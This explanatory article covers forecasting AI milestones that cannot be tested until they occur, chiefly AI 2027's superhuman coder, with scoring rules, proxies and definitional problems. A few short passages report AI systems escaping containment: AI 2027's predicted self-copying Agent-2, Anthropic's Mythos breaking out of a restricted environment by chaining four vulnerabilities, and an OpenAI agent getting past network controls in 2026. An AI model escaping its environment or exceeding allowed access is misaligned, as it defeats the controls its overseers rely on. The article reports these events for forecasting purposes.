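# Forecasting AI milestones that cannot be tested until they occur

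## What an untestable AI milestone is

An AI milestone is a stated level of AI capability, or of AI's effect on the world, whose arrival date people try to forecast. Some milestones are scores on existing tests. Others describe what a future system would do, and no existing test can show how near they are. A well-documented example is the superhuman coder, which is roughly an AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI company, far faster and more cheaply than its engineers. It comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. According to its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project is a new forecasting nonprofit and *AI 2027* is its first major release.

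Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's best-known member, had made AI forecasts before. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI hired him a year later, and much of the forecast held up. A good record on earlier questions is some reason to listen to a forecaster, but it does not test the new forecast.

### Forecasting a date

A forecaster who is unsure when something will happen spreads probability over many dates. Forecasters usually summarise this spread with a median and an 80% interval. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. The 80% interval leaves out the earliest and latest 10% of the probability each, so if a forecaster's intervals are well judged, about eight in ten events should fall inside them.

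*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the basis for the scenario's dates, gives these overall forecasts for the superhuman coder. The last row comes from three professional forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| FutureSearch (three forecasters combined) | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

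None of these medians is 2027, the year in the scenario's title. The event cannot happen before the day of the forecast but could take decades, so the probability rises to an early peak and then declines slowly. This long tail makes the median later than the peak. In April 2025, for example, one of Lifland's two models had 2027 as its most likely year and December 2028 as its median. The scenario follows a path near the peak, so its title doesn't give the authors' median estimate.

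Lifland and Jurkovic also make their forecasts conditional on there being no large catastrophe, no serious disruption of supply chains, and no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves. If one of these happens, a superhuman coder arriving later than predicted would not clearly count against the forecasts.

### Resolving and scoring a forecast

Resolving a forecast means deciding, by a stated rule, whether the event happened. With a benchmark this is fairly easy, because someone runs the test and reads off the score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey that asked for forecasts on five benchmarks related to AI research. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in Python software, the best score at the time of the forecast was 55.0%, the median forecast was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. On RE-Bench,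 a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, the starting score was 0.60, the median forecast was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. Comparing these numbers is enough to see that the median forecast was too high on SWE-Bench Verified and nearly exact on RE-Bench.

Even a benchmark milestone can have conditions beyond the score. When Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when AI would reach 1.5 on RE-Bench, they counted a result only if the AI cost no more per task than a human.

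A scoring rule then turns the probability and the outcome into a measure of accuracy. The oldest in common use is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

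The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is now the probability she gave to what happened. The same forecast gets a penalty of 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it does not. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. A 99% forecast of rain on a dry day gets a Brier score of 0.98, just under the maximum of 1, and a logarithmic score of 4.6, on a scale with no maximum.

Both rules are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating what she believes. If she believes the chance is q and announces p, her expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so announcing any other number makes her expected score worse.

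Picking deadlines turns a forecast of a date into a series of yes-or-no forecasts. Lifland's median amounts to a 50% forecast that the milestone will arrive by a deadline somewhere in 2030, and the bottom of his interval to a 10% forecast for a deadline in 2026. Each of these scores requires the outcome o, but a single outcome is weak evidence of skill, since it may stay dry on a day when 70% was the right forecast for rain. Weather forecasters can be judged on thousands of days of results, while a milestone that arrives once supplies very few.

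### The superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic define the superhuman coder (SC) as a system that would let an AI company run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. On average, each agent must complete the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Speed means the time taken to finish a task, regardless of how fast the agent writes or "thinks". Coding tasks include writing the code for an experiment, but not thinking up the experiment or deciding which of several to run first. The agents must also handle tasks from any human researcher's area of expertise, not just a few kinds of programming.

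The authors guess that the first SC will also have "research taste", or judgement about which experiments are worth doing, at least equal to that of the median researcher at a leading AI company, but they don't include this in the definition. They forecast when the leading company will have an SC internally, which may be before anyone outside can use it.

For example, a company with 1,000 research engineers could use 5% of its computers to run 30,000 SC agents, each working 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. If the work divided up perfectly, their coding output would equal that of 900,000 copies of that engineer.

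Forecasters care about the SC because AI research runs on code, so a system like this would speed up the development of its own successors. Jurkovic estimates that an SC would make algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to more computing power) 5.5 times as fast, with an 80% interval of 2 to 20. Lifland estimates 8.5 times, with an interval of 2.5 to 40. These figures are deliberately small compared with 900,000 engineers, because experiments still need computing power and someone or something still has to choose them. Lifland and Jurkovic also attribute only half of AI progress in 2024 to algorithms and the rest to growth in computing power. If computing power kept growing at its old pace, their estimates would imply overall progress about 3.3 times (Jurkovic) and 4.8 times (Lifland) as fast as before. Several years of advances would still happen in one year, and in the scenario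 this speedup leads to later milestones, such as an AI that automates the research as well as the coding.

So a good deal depends on the date. The AI Futures Project has since moved its main coding forecast to a somewhat weaker milestone, the automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses this milestone, which is about as hard to test for in advance as the earlier one.

### A forecast without a gauge

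No forecast can be scored before its date, but the rain gauge used to score tomorrow's rain forecast already works. Anyone can check the gauge by pouring in a measured cup of water, and can compare yesterday's forecast with yesterday's reading. For the SC, nobody can yet build the corresponding instrument, which would be a procedure for measuring how far today's AI systems are from the milestone.

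Today's systems don't meet the definition of an SC, but neither did systems in 2015, so this check doesn't show how the gap has changed. To learn more, a forecaster has to choose something measurable and guess what its value will be when the SC arrives. Lifland and Jurkovic used the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. Lifland's median for the horizon an SC would need was 10 years and Jurkovic's was six weeks, a difference of a factor of about 80, even though they were co-authors working from the same data.

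A forecast can take a long time to score without being untestable. An astronomer's forecast of an eclipse in 2090 will stay unscored for longer than most SC forecasts, but the theory behind it has passed the same test many times, and observers know exactly what to look for. The means of measuring an SC, by contrast, will arrive only when the SC does.

People can check the reasoning beforehand. In December 2025 the authors added a note about a bug in their simulation, which was supposed to phase in the speed-up from AI gradually. In their worked example, AI research halfway to the SC should have been running at 1.87 times its normal pace, but the code made it 3.06. They estimated that the bug changed the model's median by about nine months. Fixing it made the forecast reflect their assumptions more accurately, but debugging could not show whether those assumptions were right.

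### Why the forecast can still fail

Such forecasts can still be proved wrong if they have a deadline, even if nobody has ever seen an SC. The claim "there will be an SC by 31 March 2027" fails if April begins and there is no SC. A forecaster who gave it 60% would then get a Brier score of 0.36, and one who gave it 5% would get 0.0025.

This works only if people would recognise an SC when it came. Suppose an observer gave the claim a 20% chance, and thinks there is an 80% chance that outsiders would have learned of a real SC by the time of judging. Hearing nothing should lower the observer's estimate from 20% to about 5%. If outsiders had only a 30% chance of learning of it, the estimate should fall only to about 15%, and scoring the forecast as a failure would be premature. Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% interval for the gap between what a company has internally and what it has released runs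 from about a week to six months, so a careful judge of the March claim might want to wait until the autumn of 2027 before scoring it.

A dated claim also needs a definition that someone can apply. Otherwise, two people could disagree about whether the prediction had come true by the deadline. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives reasons to doubt that date, but it first has to spell out what would count as the prediction coming true.

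A missed deadline is much weaker evidence against a forecast spread over many dates than against a prediction of a single date. Lifland's interval runs past 2050, and if March 2027 ended without the milestone, that would rule out only the small share of his probability that fell before then.

### Predictions marked "Not Yet Testable"

People who track AI forecasts have had to account for predictions that cannot yet be tested. One tracker, unaffiliated with *AI 2027*, breaks the scenario into 53 separate predictions. Each has its own page with the original claim, the evidence for and against it, its status, and what would change that status. AI agents collect new evidence every week, and the maintainer approves each change. In April 2026, the predictions were divided among the six statuses as follows:

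| Status | Number of predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On Track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not Yet Testable | 9 |

The maintainer's headline result was that 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%, were confirmed, ahead or on track. Excluding the nine untestable predictions raises that share to 61%, while counting only confirmed predictions among all 53 lowers it to 26%. All three figures describe the table fairly, but "on track" is itself a forecast and does not belong in the same total as predictions that have already come true.

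A milestone can be untestable because its date has not arrived or because there is no clear public evidence to test it against. The scenario includes a training run of 10²⁸ arithmetic operations that finishes in 2027. Outsiders already estimate the size of training runs, so the main obstacle to testing that claim is that the date has not arrived. A claim that AI makes a company's research 1.5 times as fast is harder to test, even after its date passes. The maintainer thought there was strong evidence that AI was useful inside the companies, but had seen no clean public demonstration of that figure. The SC is hard to test for both reasons.

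An untestable milestone can become testable. *AI 2027* predicted that a system it calls Agent-2 might be able to escape, hack into servers and copy itself. Nobody could test this until a comparable system existed. A year after publication, there was a system to test, and FutureSearch compared the passage with Anthropic's tests of its Mythos model. Mythos had broken out of a restricted environment by chaining four software vulnerabilities. However, the researchers had told it to try to get out, and escaping on instruction falls some way short of surviving and copying itself unaided.

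Other scorekeepers leave such claims out. The creator of the Manifold prediction market question *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* promises to avoid anything that is "impossible to resolve accurately". A good score there doesn't measure the accuracy of the excluded claims, which could easily include the SC. Leaving claims out in this way can make a forecast look much better than it is. In July 2025, when about 13% of the scenario's timeline had passed, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) objected to an earlier tracker's claim of "100% accuracy" and asked which predictions the tracker had resolved.

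## Finding which parts of a milestone's definition can be tested

Leaving the superhuman coder off a scorecard altogether wastes some information. The milestone's definition combines several requirements, and people with the right access could already measure part of each.

| Requirement | What someone could measure now | Who could do it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the computing budget | The share of its chips that current agents use | The company | The running cost of a future SC |
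| 30 agents per research engineer | How many current agents fit into that 5% | The company, and outsiders very roughly | The same, plus a rule for changes in staff |
| 30 times the speed | Finishing times on tasks of up to about a day | Outside testers | Longer tasks, and a rule about waiting time |
| The best engineer as the comparison | The times of hired professionals | Outside testers | The best engineer's own times, and a rule about AI tools |
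| Every researcher's area | Success on a sample of each team's tasks | The company | Access for outsiders, and a way to cover every task |

A company can check the computing budget and the number of agents from its own records. Suppose the company from the earlier example, with its 1,000 research engineers and 30,000 agents, has a million AI chips. The agents may use 50,000 of them, or about 1.7 each, and the company can easily test whether its current model runs on that many. Nobody knows whether an SC would, since a better model might have to "think" for much longer about each task. The required number of agents also depends on how many engineers the company employs. If it lays off half of them, it needs only half as many agents, even though its AI hasn't improved.

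Lifland and Jurkovic also describe the SC as 30 times faster and 30 times cheaper than the best humans, which is not quite the same requirement. Suppose the 1,000 engineers cost $1 million each a year and 5% of the company's computing costs $1 billion. Each of the 30,000 agents then costs about $33,000 a year, a thirtieth of what an engineer costs. But each agent also works 30 times as fast, so a finished task costs a nine-hundredth as much. Anyone designing a test would have to choose whether to compare the cost of a year's work or the cost of a finished task.

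There is some data on speed. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do, had timed AIs and people on the same tasks, and Lifland and Jurkovic worked out that the AIs of early 2025 were about five times as fast on average. However, the best of those systems could complete only 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff told METR they were on average around 12 times as productive with the company's best unreleased model as without AI. That figure seems closer to the target, but it comes from informal polls and interviews and describes people working with AI. The SC has to outpace the company's best engineer with no human help.

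Any measurement of speed also needs a rule for counting waiting time. If an engineer spends 60 hours on a task, 12 of them waiting for a test run to finish, then an agent that wrote the code instantly would still take 12 hours, making it only five times as fast.

The best engineer is an awkward standard for comparison. A company would have to decide who that is, then take this person off other work for weeks to redo tasks while being timed. The definition also doesn't say whether the engineer may use AI, which engineers now use to write code. If the engineer may use the latest tools, the SC has to beat a target that rises with every new model. If not, the SC is compared with a way of working that fewer and fewer engineers follow.

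The requirement to handle every researcher's area covers all tasks, so a single failure can refute it, but successes can't fully confirm it. If an AI completes all 100 tasks that an evaluator draws at random, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Those failures might all be in one speciality that is essential to the company.

### Why the tests are missing

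These measurements are not a full test, for four reasons. One is that nobody has made long enough tasks and collected human baselines, or records of how long skilled people take, for them. When Lifland and Jurkovic wrote, the human baselines on RE-Bench covered at most 8 hours of work, far short of the six weeks or 10 years they thought an SC would need to handle.

A test can also require a system that doesn't exist yet. The number of chips per agent is an example, and the problem is worse for the automated coder (AC), an AI that can do all of a leading company's coding without its human coders. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) formally defines an AC as if it were "dropped into present day", meaning December 2025. Using 5% of the company's computing power, the AC would have to be as productive on its own as the company's human coders would be without AI. By the time an AC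 exists, nobody can put it to work in the company as it was in December 2025, and the coders will have spent more years relying on AI.

Other facts already exist, but only inside a company. In 2026 Anthropic let METR study its internal data for 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic then redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence METR had found most convincing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026) that the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors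 how to go faster. Access therefore helps, but outsiders still have to trust METR's estimate of AI's share of the speed-up, which is the figure that matters most here.

The remaining obstacle is a preference that nobody observes. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described the AC more simply, as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Companies don't have to make that choice, and one with this preference would probably keep both, because engineers and AI together get more done than either alone. An AC could therefore arrive without layoffs. Layoffs wouldn't prove much either, since companies also lay people off to save money. Someone could ask the managers, but they would be guessing about a choice they have never faced.

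The formal version of the AC at least suggests an experiment. A company could give the same coding tasks to a team of people without AI and to a group of AI agents without people, then compare the results after three months. Unlike speculation about firing, this would show how far today's agents fall short.

### The gap with no marker of its own

In one of their two models, Lifland and Jurkovic divide the distance between mastering RE-Bench and reaching the SC into seven gaps, and for each they name an achievement that would show AI had crossed it. Most of these are concrete. To cross the engineering complexity gap, for instance, an AI has to complete software projects that take people about a month and require changing more than 20,000 lines in a codebase of over 500,000. It has to do this with 80% reliability, at the same cost and speed as humans. For the next gap, it has to do the same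 from a vague description, without ready-made tests for its code.

The last gap, "other task difficulty gaps", covers whatever the forecasters did not think of. Its only marker is "SC achieved". Lifland's median estimate of its size was 5.5 months of progress at the 2024 pace, Jurkovic's was 3 months, and the FutureSearch forecasters' was 14.7 months, with an 80% interval from 2 months to almost 5 years. Depending on the forecaster, this gap makes up between 9% and 20% of the sum of the medians for all seven gaps.

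Including it is more honest than assuming the list is complete. But if AI crosses the other six gaps and there is still no SC, nobody will be able to tell whether SC is one month or five years away.

### Faithful wordings and decidable wordings

A milestone's wording should be both faithful and decidable, but this is hard to achieve. Wording is faithful if it describes what people care about, and decidable if strangers with the same evidence would reach the same verdict.

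| Kind of wording | Example | Faithful? | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical quantity | SC | Mostly, though the 30s are arbitrary | Only with company records, long tasks and extra rules |
| Counterfactual choice | AC | Yes, if the question is whether AI can replace the coders | No, because nobody observes the choice |
| Bundle of tests | Metaculus's "weakly general AI" | Only loosely | Yes, if someone runs all the tests |
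| Panel's verdict | The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question | As far as the panelists judge well | Yes, while the panel keeps voting |

*Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander, 2023) describes the requirements of the "weakly general AI" question on Metaculus, a forecasting website. An AI must pass the SAT (the American university entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games, explain its choices and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a human. Some of these tests no longer exist in their original form. The question takes its Turing test standard from the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest last held in 2019, and the SAT has moved from paper to an adaptive digital exam. Substitutes are available, but someone has to decide whether they meet the question's requirements.

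Someone also has to run every test on the same system. Alexander quotes one of the site's top 100 forecasters, who worried more about whether any AI would take all the tests than about whether one could pass them. If nobody runs the video game test, the question can stay open for years after AI can do everything on the list.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, has a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost everything people can. The answer depends on whether a majority of the panelists agree that AGI exists. Such a question will get an answer as long as the panel votes, but strictly speaking it is about the panelists' opinions, which could be out of date.

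Some evidence suggests that experts can be years out of date about what AI has done. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. She repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording and mostly new respondents. By then AI had already reached several of the milestones, including "play well enough to win the World Series of Poker". A program called Pluribus had beaten a group of players that included a World Series champion in 2019, and three judges later agreed that this met the definition. The median forecast in the 2022 survey was that AI would reach this milestone in 2027. A panel that studied the evidence before voting would presumably do better than people filling in a long questionnaire, but it could still be years before a majority agreed that a milestone had been reached.

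The milestones in this survey were much more concrete than an SC but were still hard to grade. Nobody had entered Pluribus in the World Series of Poker, so the judges had to decide what "well enough" meant. Alexander calls his own grading "hard and subjective", and his tables are partly inconsistent. The table for the 2016 survey shows that AI could turn a video into a 3D model in 2021 and transcribe accented speech as well as a human in 2022, but the table for the 2022 survey shows neither milestone as reached. As a result, the article has 11 of the 32 milestones reached in one place and nine in another.

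Wording affects the forecasts too. In Grace's 2016 survey, the median forecast for when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the median was 2138.

Second Thoughts' blog post *Toward Better AI Milestones* proposes candidate milestones meant to be clear and to matter in the real world. One was the share of open requests on public software projects that an AI can handle. Once AI can handle a request, somebody will use it to do so, so the requests still open are the ones AI can't handle, and the share stays near zero however good AI becomes. The post calls this "self-polluting". Only two candidates seemed to meet every criterion, acing the Putnam mathematics competition and doing the laundry in a stranger's house, and neither is much use for forecasting an SC.

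Some forecasters accept vague milestones because they can't find a precise definition that captures what they care about. In a discussion of *broad timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant objected that nobody could say what makes people "permanently unemployable" as opposed to unemployed, and that such milestones would become less useful as they got closer. The person who replied agreed that the milestones were vague, but wanted to know how long people have left to influence how AI turns out and could find no crisp definition that served this purpose. This defence is reasonable for someone planning a career, but it doesn't help anyone who later has to score the forecast.

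### From SC to AC to SAR

The AI Futures Project made the AC its main coding milestone in December 2025. The AC has a weaker efficiency requirement than the SC. In November 2026 the project changed its main target again, to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which automates research as well as coding (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

The definition of the SAR had itself become easier to meet. In the work for *AI 2027*, a SAR had to match what a company's best researchers could do if they were 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. Since December 2025, a SAR using 1% of the company's computing power has only had to be as good at choosing and interpreting experiments as a staff made up entirely of researchers at the level of the company's best. It must also qualify as an AC. The November version is less technical. It is met when a company would rather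 fire all its researchers and rely on AI than have the best human researchers in the world with no AI, which is another preference that nobody observes.

Forecasters can have good reasons to change milestones, but the changes make their record easy to misread. Lifland's median for the SC in April 2025 was 2030. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives his August 2026 median for the AC as January 2030. The AC is easier and should come first, so the similar dates mean that he had come to expect slower progress. In the project's December 2025 model with Lifland's settings, the SC arrived about a year after the AC, so his median for the same milestone had probably moved later by about a year.

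Kokotajlo's record is even harder to read. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists his medians for AGI since 2018. The 2018 median, 2070, is a rough conversion of a 30% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The November 2020 entry is about a "point of no return", and the November 2023 entry is about automating 99% of fully remote jobs. The list gives a fair idea of how his views changed, but a scorekeeper couldn't treat it as a series of forecasts of one event. Newspapers also compared the most likely year in *AI 2027* with later medians, which made the authors' change of mind look bigger than it was.

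The old forecasts still apply, and the order of the milestones helps in scoring them. Any SC would also be an AC, so if there is no AC by the end of 2027, a forecast of an SC by then has failed. But an AC or even a SAR could fall well short of an SC's numbers and speed, so the arrival of either wouldn't establish that an SC exists. Someone therefore has to keep checking for an SC after the forecasters have moved on to other milestones.

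### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The August 2026 update also clarified what the forecast dates mean. The AI Futures Project conceded that it had never been clear whether its forecasts were for when milestones would actually arrive or for when they would arrive if nobody slowed AI down. Its supplementary notes implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of the authors had assumed there would be none. From then on, every forecast was conditional on AI progressing "as fast as is technically feasible". The authors think this is more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

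Between December 2025 and August 2026, Lifland's median for the AC moved from mid-2032 to January 2030. A reader can't tell how much of the change, if any, comes from settling the condition.

If a slowdown happens and the AC misses its date, the forecast can't be scored, because nobody can find out when the AC would have arrived without the slowdown. Excusing these misses but counting a success whenever the AC arrives on time despite a slowdown would distort the score, even though such an AC would surely have arrived on time without one.

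To see why, suppose there are 100 forecasts like this one, and progress is deliberately slowed in half of them. Without a slowdown, the milestone meets its deadline in 25 cases out of 50. With a slowdown, it does so in 15 out of 50, and a lenient judge cancels the other 35 forecasts. The judge then scores 65 forecasts, of which 40, or 62%, came true. A forecaster who honestly gives the 50% chance that applies without a slowdown will get a worse Brier score than one who says 62%. To avoid this, the judge has to decide whether there was a slowdown without considering the outcome, and cancel every forecast where there was one, including those that came true.

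Whether the pauses of 2026 count as a slowdown depends on how literally one reads the condition "as fast as is technically feasible". OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and in September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past its network controls. Read literally, the condition had stopped being true by then, and perhaps long before, since companies routinely hold models back for safety testing.

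The effect of the pauses on these forecasts looks small so far. The forecasts concern whichever company is in the lead, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed covers the period up to October 2026. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI had released new versions of its Astra and Sol models by late November. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive for a voluntary slowdown, but companies can support a slowdown without carrying it out. Lifland and colleagues evidently didn't think the pauses had invalidated their forecasts, since on 10 November they predicted that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

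The word "substantial" makes the condition more sensible but also gives a judge more to argue about. The same post calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies and governments follow this advice, its 2027 forecast will never be scored.

### Paying for a test

One could object that much of what can't be tested now could be if someone chose to fund the tests. AI companies spend enormous sums, and they or others could commission month-long coding tasks and pay good engineers to do them.

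The objection is largely right for the shorter estimates of what an SC needs. Second Thoughts points out that each human result on a one-month task takes a person-month of work. Suppose a test has 50 six-week tasks and three engineers attempt each one. That comes to 900 weeks of work, or about 17 years. At $500,000 a year per engineer, the work would cost a little under $9 million, which is a lot for a nonprofit but very little for a leading AI company.

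The longer estimates are harder to test. Lifland and Jurkovic give a median of six months for the horizon needed on real work, timed against the best people with strong incentives. The 10-year figure is for tasks like METR's, timed in METR's usual way. With six-month tasks, the same test would take 75 person-years of work and cost about $38 million. With 10-year tasks, it would cost $750 million, and a test begun in 2026 would not produce human results until 2036, six years after Lifland's median date for the SC.

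The test tasks also have to keep getting longer. If AI's time horizon doubles every 4.5 months, as Lifland and Jurkovic estimated, then after two years the tasks need to be about 40 times as long, and people need to spend about 40 times as much time on them. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would more or less have given up measuring time horizons by 2027 for this reason.

Apart from the expense, the solutions may end up in the next model's training data once the tasks are public. Engineers who find AI useful may also refuse to work for six weeks without it. METR suspects that a similar reluctance biased one of its studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

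The tasks may be unrepresentative as well. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut problems because a machine must be able to grade the answers. He finds that OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work show AI managing far shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. If he is right, a company's own backlog would make a better test than tasks written for the purpose, but outsiders would need permission to use it.

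Money would therefore buy the missing tasks and baselines, at least for tasks up to a few months long. It can't supply a system that doesn't exist or reveal a preference that no company has had to act on. A company that wants to keep its records secret also won't share them for a few million dollars.

### The superhuman coder as a question someone could resolve

With access to a company, an evaluator could resolve something close to the SC. The forecasters and the evaluator would have to agree on a question like this one in advance:

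By 31 December 2028, will the evaluator report that an AI system at one of five named companies has passed the following test?

- The evaluator draws 100 coding tasks at random from those that the company's top-rated tenth of research engineers finished in the past six months. Each took the engineer between one and six weeks, and every research team supplies at least three.
- The AI starts with the same instructions and code as the engineer did, and gets no human help.
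- Reviewers who don't know which work is the AI's find at least 90 of its results as good as the engineer's.
- Leaving out time spent waiting for experiments to run, the AI takes on average no more than a thirtieth of the engineer's recorded time.
- The company's records show that 5% of its computing power could run 30 such agents for every research engineer, at that speed.

If governments or the companies themselves halt the largest training runs at all five companies for more than 90 days, the evaluator cancels the question, whatever the AI can do by then. If none of the companies allows the test, there is no result and nobody gets a score.

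Because the engineers have already done the tasks, nobody has to pay for human baselines. The rules also specify how to treat waiting time and slowdowns. But the question leaves out much of the original milestone. An AI that passes 90 of 100 tasks could have a true success rate from about 82% to 95%, and three tasks from a team may not cover the speciality where the AI fails. The six-week limit matches Jurkovic's median for the horizon an SC needs, but if Lifland's figure of 10 years is right, a system could pass and still be far from being an SC. The question covers the unknown difficulties in the last of the seven gaps only if they happen to show up in the sample.

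The comparison is also no longer with the best engineer, because the recorded times come from a larger group of very good engineers, most of whom will have used AI. As AI improves, they will give it whatever tasks it can do, and the tasks they still do themselves will be the ones that are hardest for AI. Close to the milestone, there may be fewer than 100 tasks left that took a person more than a week. The evaluator could avoid this by choosing the sample in 2026, but the companies would then have two years to train new models on code that contains the answers.

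Finally, the recorded date of a pass would depend on when the evaluator ran the test. If the evaluator visits once a year, a company could have an SC for most of a year before anyone outside reports it.

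## Choosing a proxy and linking it to the milestone

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the milestone. To forecast a date with one, a forecaster needs its present value, a growth law (a rule for how the proxy changes over time) and a threshold (the value the proxy will have when the milestone arrives). After choosing all three, the forecaster can calculate the date.

Testing each new AI model adds a point to the curve, which can improve estimates of the present value and the growth law. But data on today's systems can't determine the threshold, because measuring the time horizon of an SC, for instance, requires an SC. Until one exists, forecasters can only argue for one threshold over another.

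The AI Futures Project and its co-authors have published forecasts using four proxies:

| Proxy | Present value | Growth law | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon (April 2025) | 15 minutes at 80% reliability | Doubles every 4.5 months, perhaps speeding up | 10 years (Lifland) or six weeks (Jurkovic) |
| RE-Bench plus gaps (April 2025) | A score of about 0.6 | An S-shaped curve, then a number of months for each gap | A score of 1.5, then seven gaps |
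| Coding uplift (August 2026) | 2x (Kokotajlo) | Uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months | 20x |
| Leading company's revenue (August 2026) | Annualised revenue | Grows 5 to 7 times a year | A guess at the revenue that goes with an AC |

### Extending the time horizon

Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that could complete 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. They count horizons in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours and a month about 167. If the doubling time stays constant, the wait is

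months = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present horizon).

Lifland's threshold of 10 years is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times 15 minutes. Going from 15 minutes to that threshold takes 16.3 doublings, or 73 months at 4.5 months per doubling.

The forecasters also thought that growth might speed up, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on, and the first n of them take 45(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. This sum never reaches 45, so under this growth law AI passes every possible threshold within 45 months. Lifland and Jurkovic thought there was a 10% chance that each doubling would instead take 10% longer than the last, in which case the sum is 45(1.1ⁿ − 1) and grows without limit.

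The table applies all three growth laws to Lifland's median threshold and to the ends of his 80% interval.

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Months if doublings stay the same | Months if each is 10% shorter | Months if each is 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.4 | 42 | 28 | 65 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 | 168 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 | 41 | 366 |

If the doubling time stays constant, raising the threshold from one month to 1,200 years delays the forecast date by more than five years, from September 2028 to late 2033, counting from March 2025. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the delay is 13 months. A forecaster who is sure that growth will speed up this way hardly needs to know the threshold, but the forecast then depends almost entirely on the assumption about growth.

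These sums omit the model's other adjustments. The forecasters added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than the ones they release. They also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, which brings the date forward a lot. Lifland's published median for the time-horizon method was August 2027, earlier than the table gives for a 10-year threshold under any growth law.

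The doubling time was uncertain too. Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% interval ran from 2.5 to 9 months. With constant doubling, reaching a 10-year threshold would therefore take anywhere from 41 to 147 months, a wider range than uncertainty about the threshold produces. However, new models soon provide evidence about the doubling time. In January 2026, when the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that by early March METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra already thought her forecast was much too low. METR's estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but within two months she had learned something about how time horizons grow. She could not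 have learned what horizon an SC needs in the same way.

### Arguing about the threshold

Lifland got 10 years by multiplying six months, the horizon he thought an SC would need on real work, by 20 to allow for how that work differs from METR's tests. The tests have clearer goals and better feedback than most real work. The people METR timed were competent but not the best, and they were new to the code. On problems in METR's own software, such people took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If the human times are too long, an AI with a measured horizon of six months can really do only much shorter tasks.

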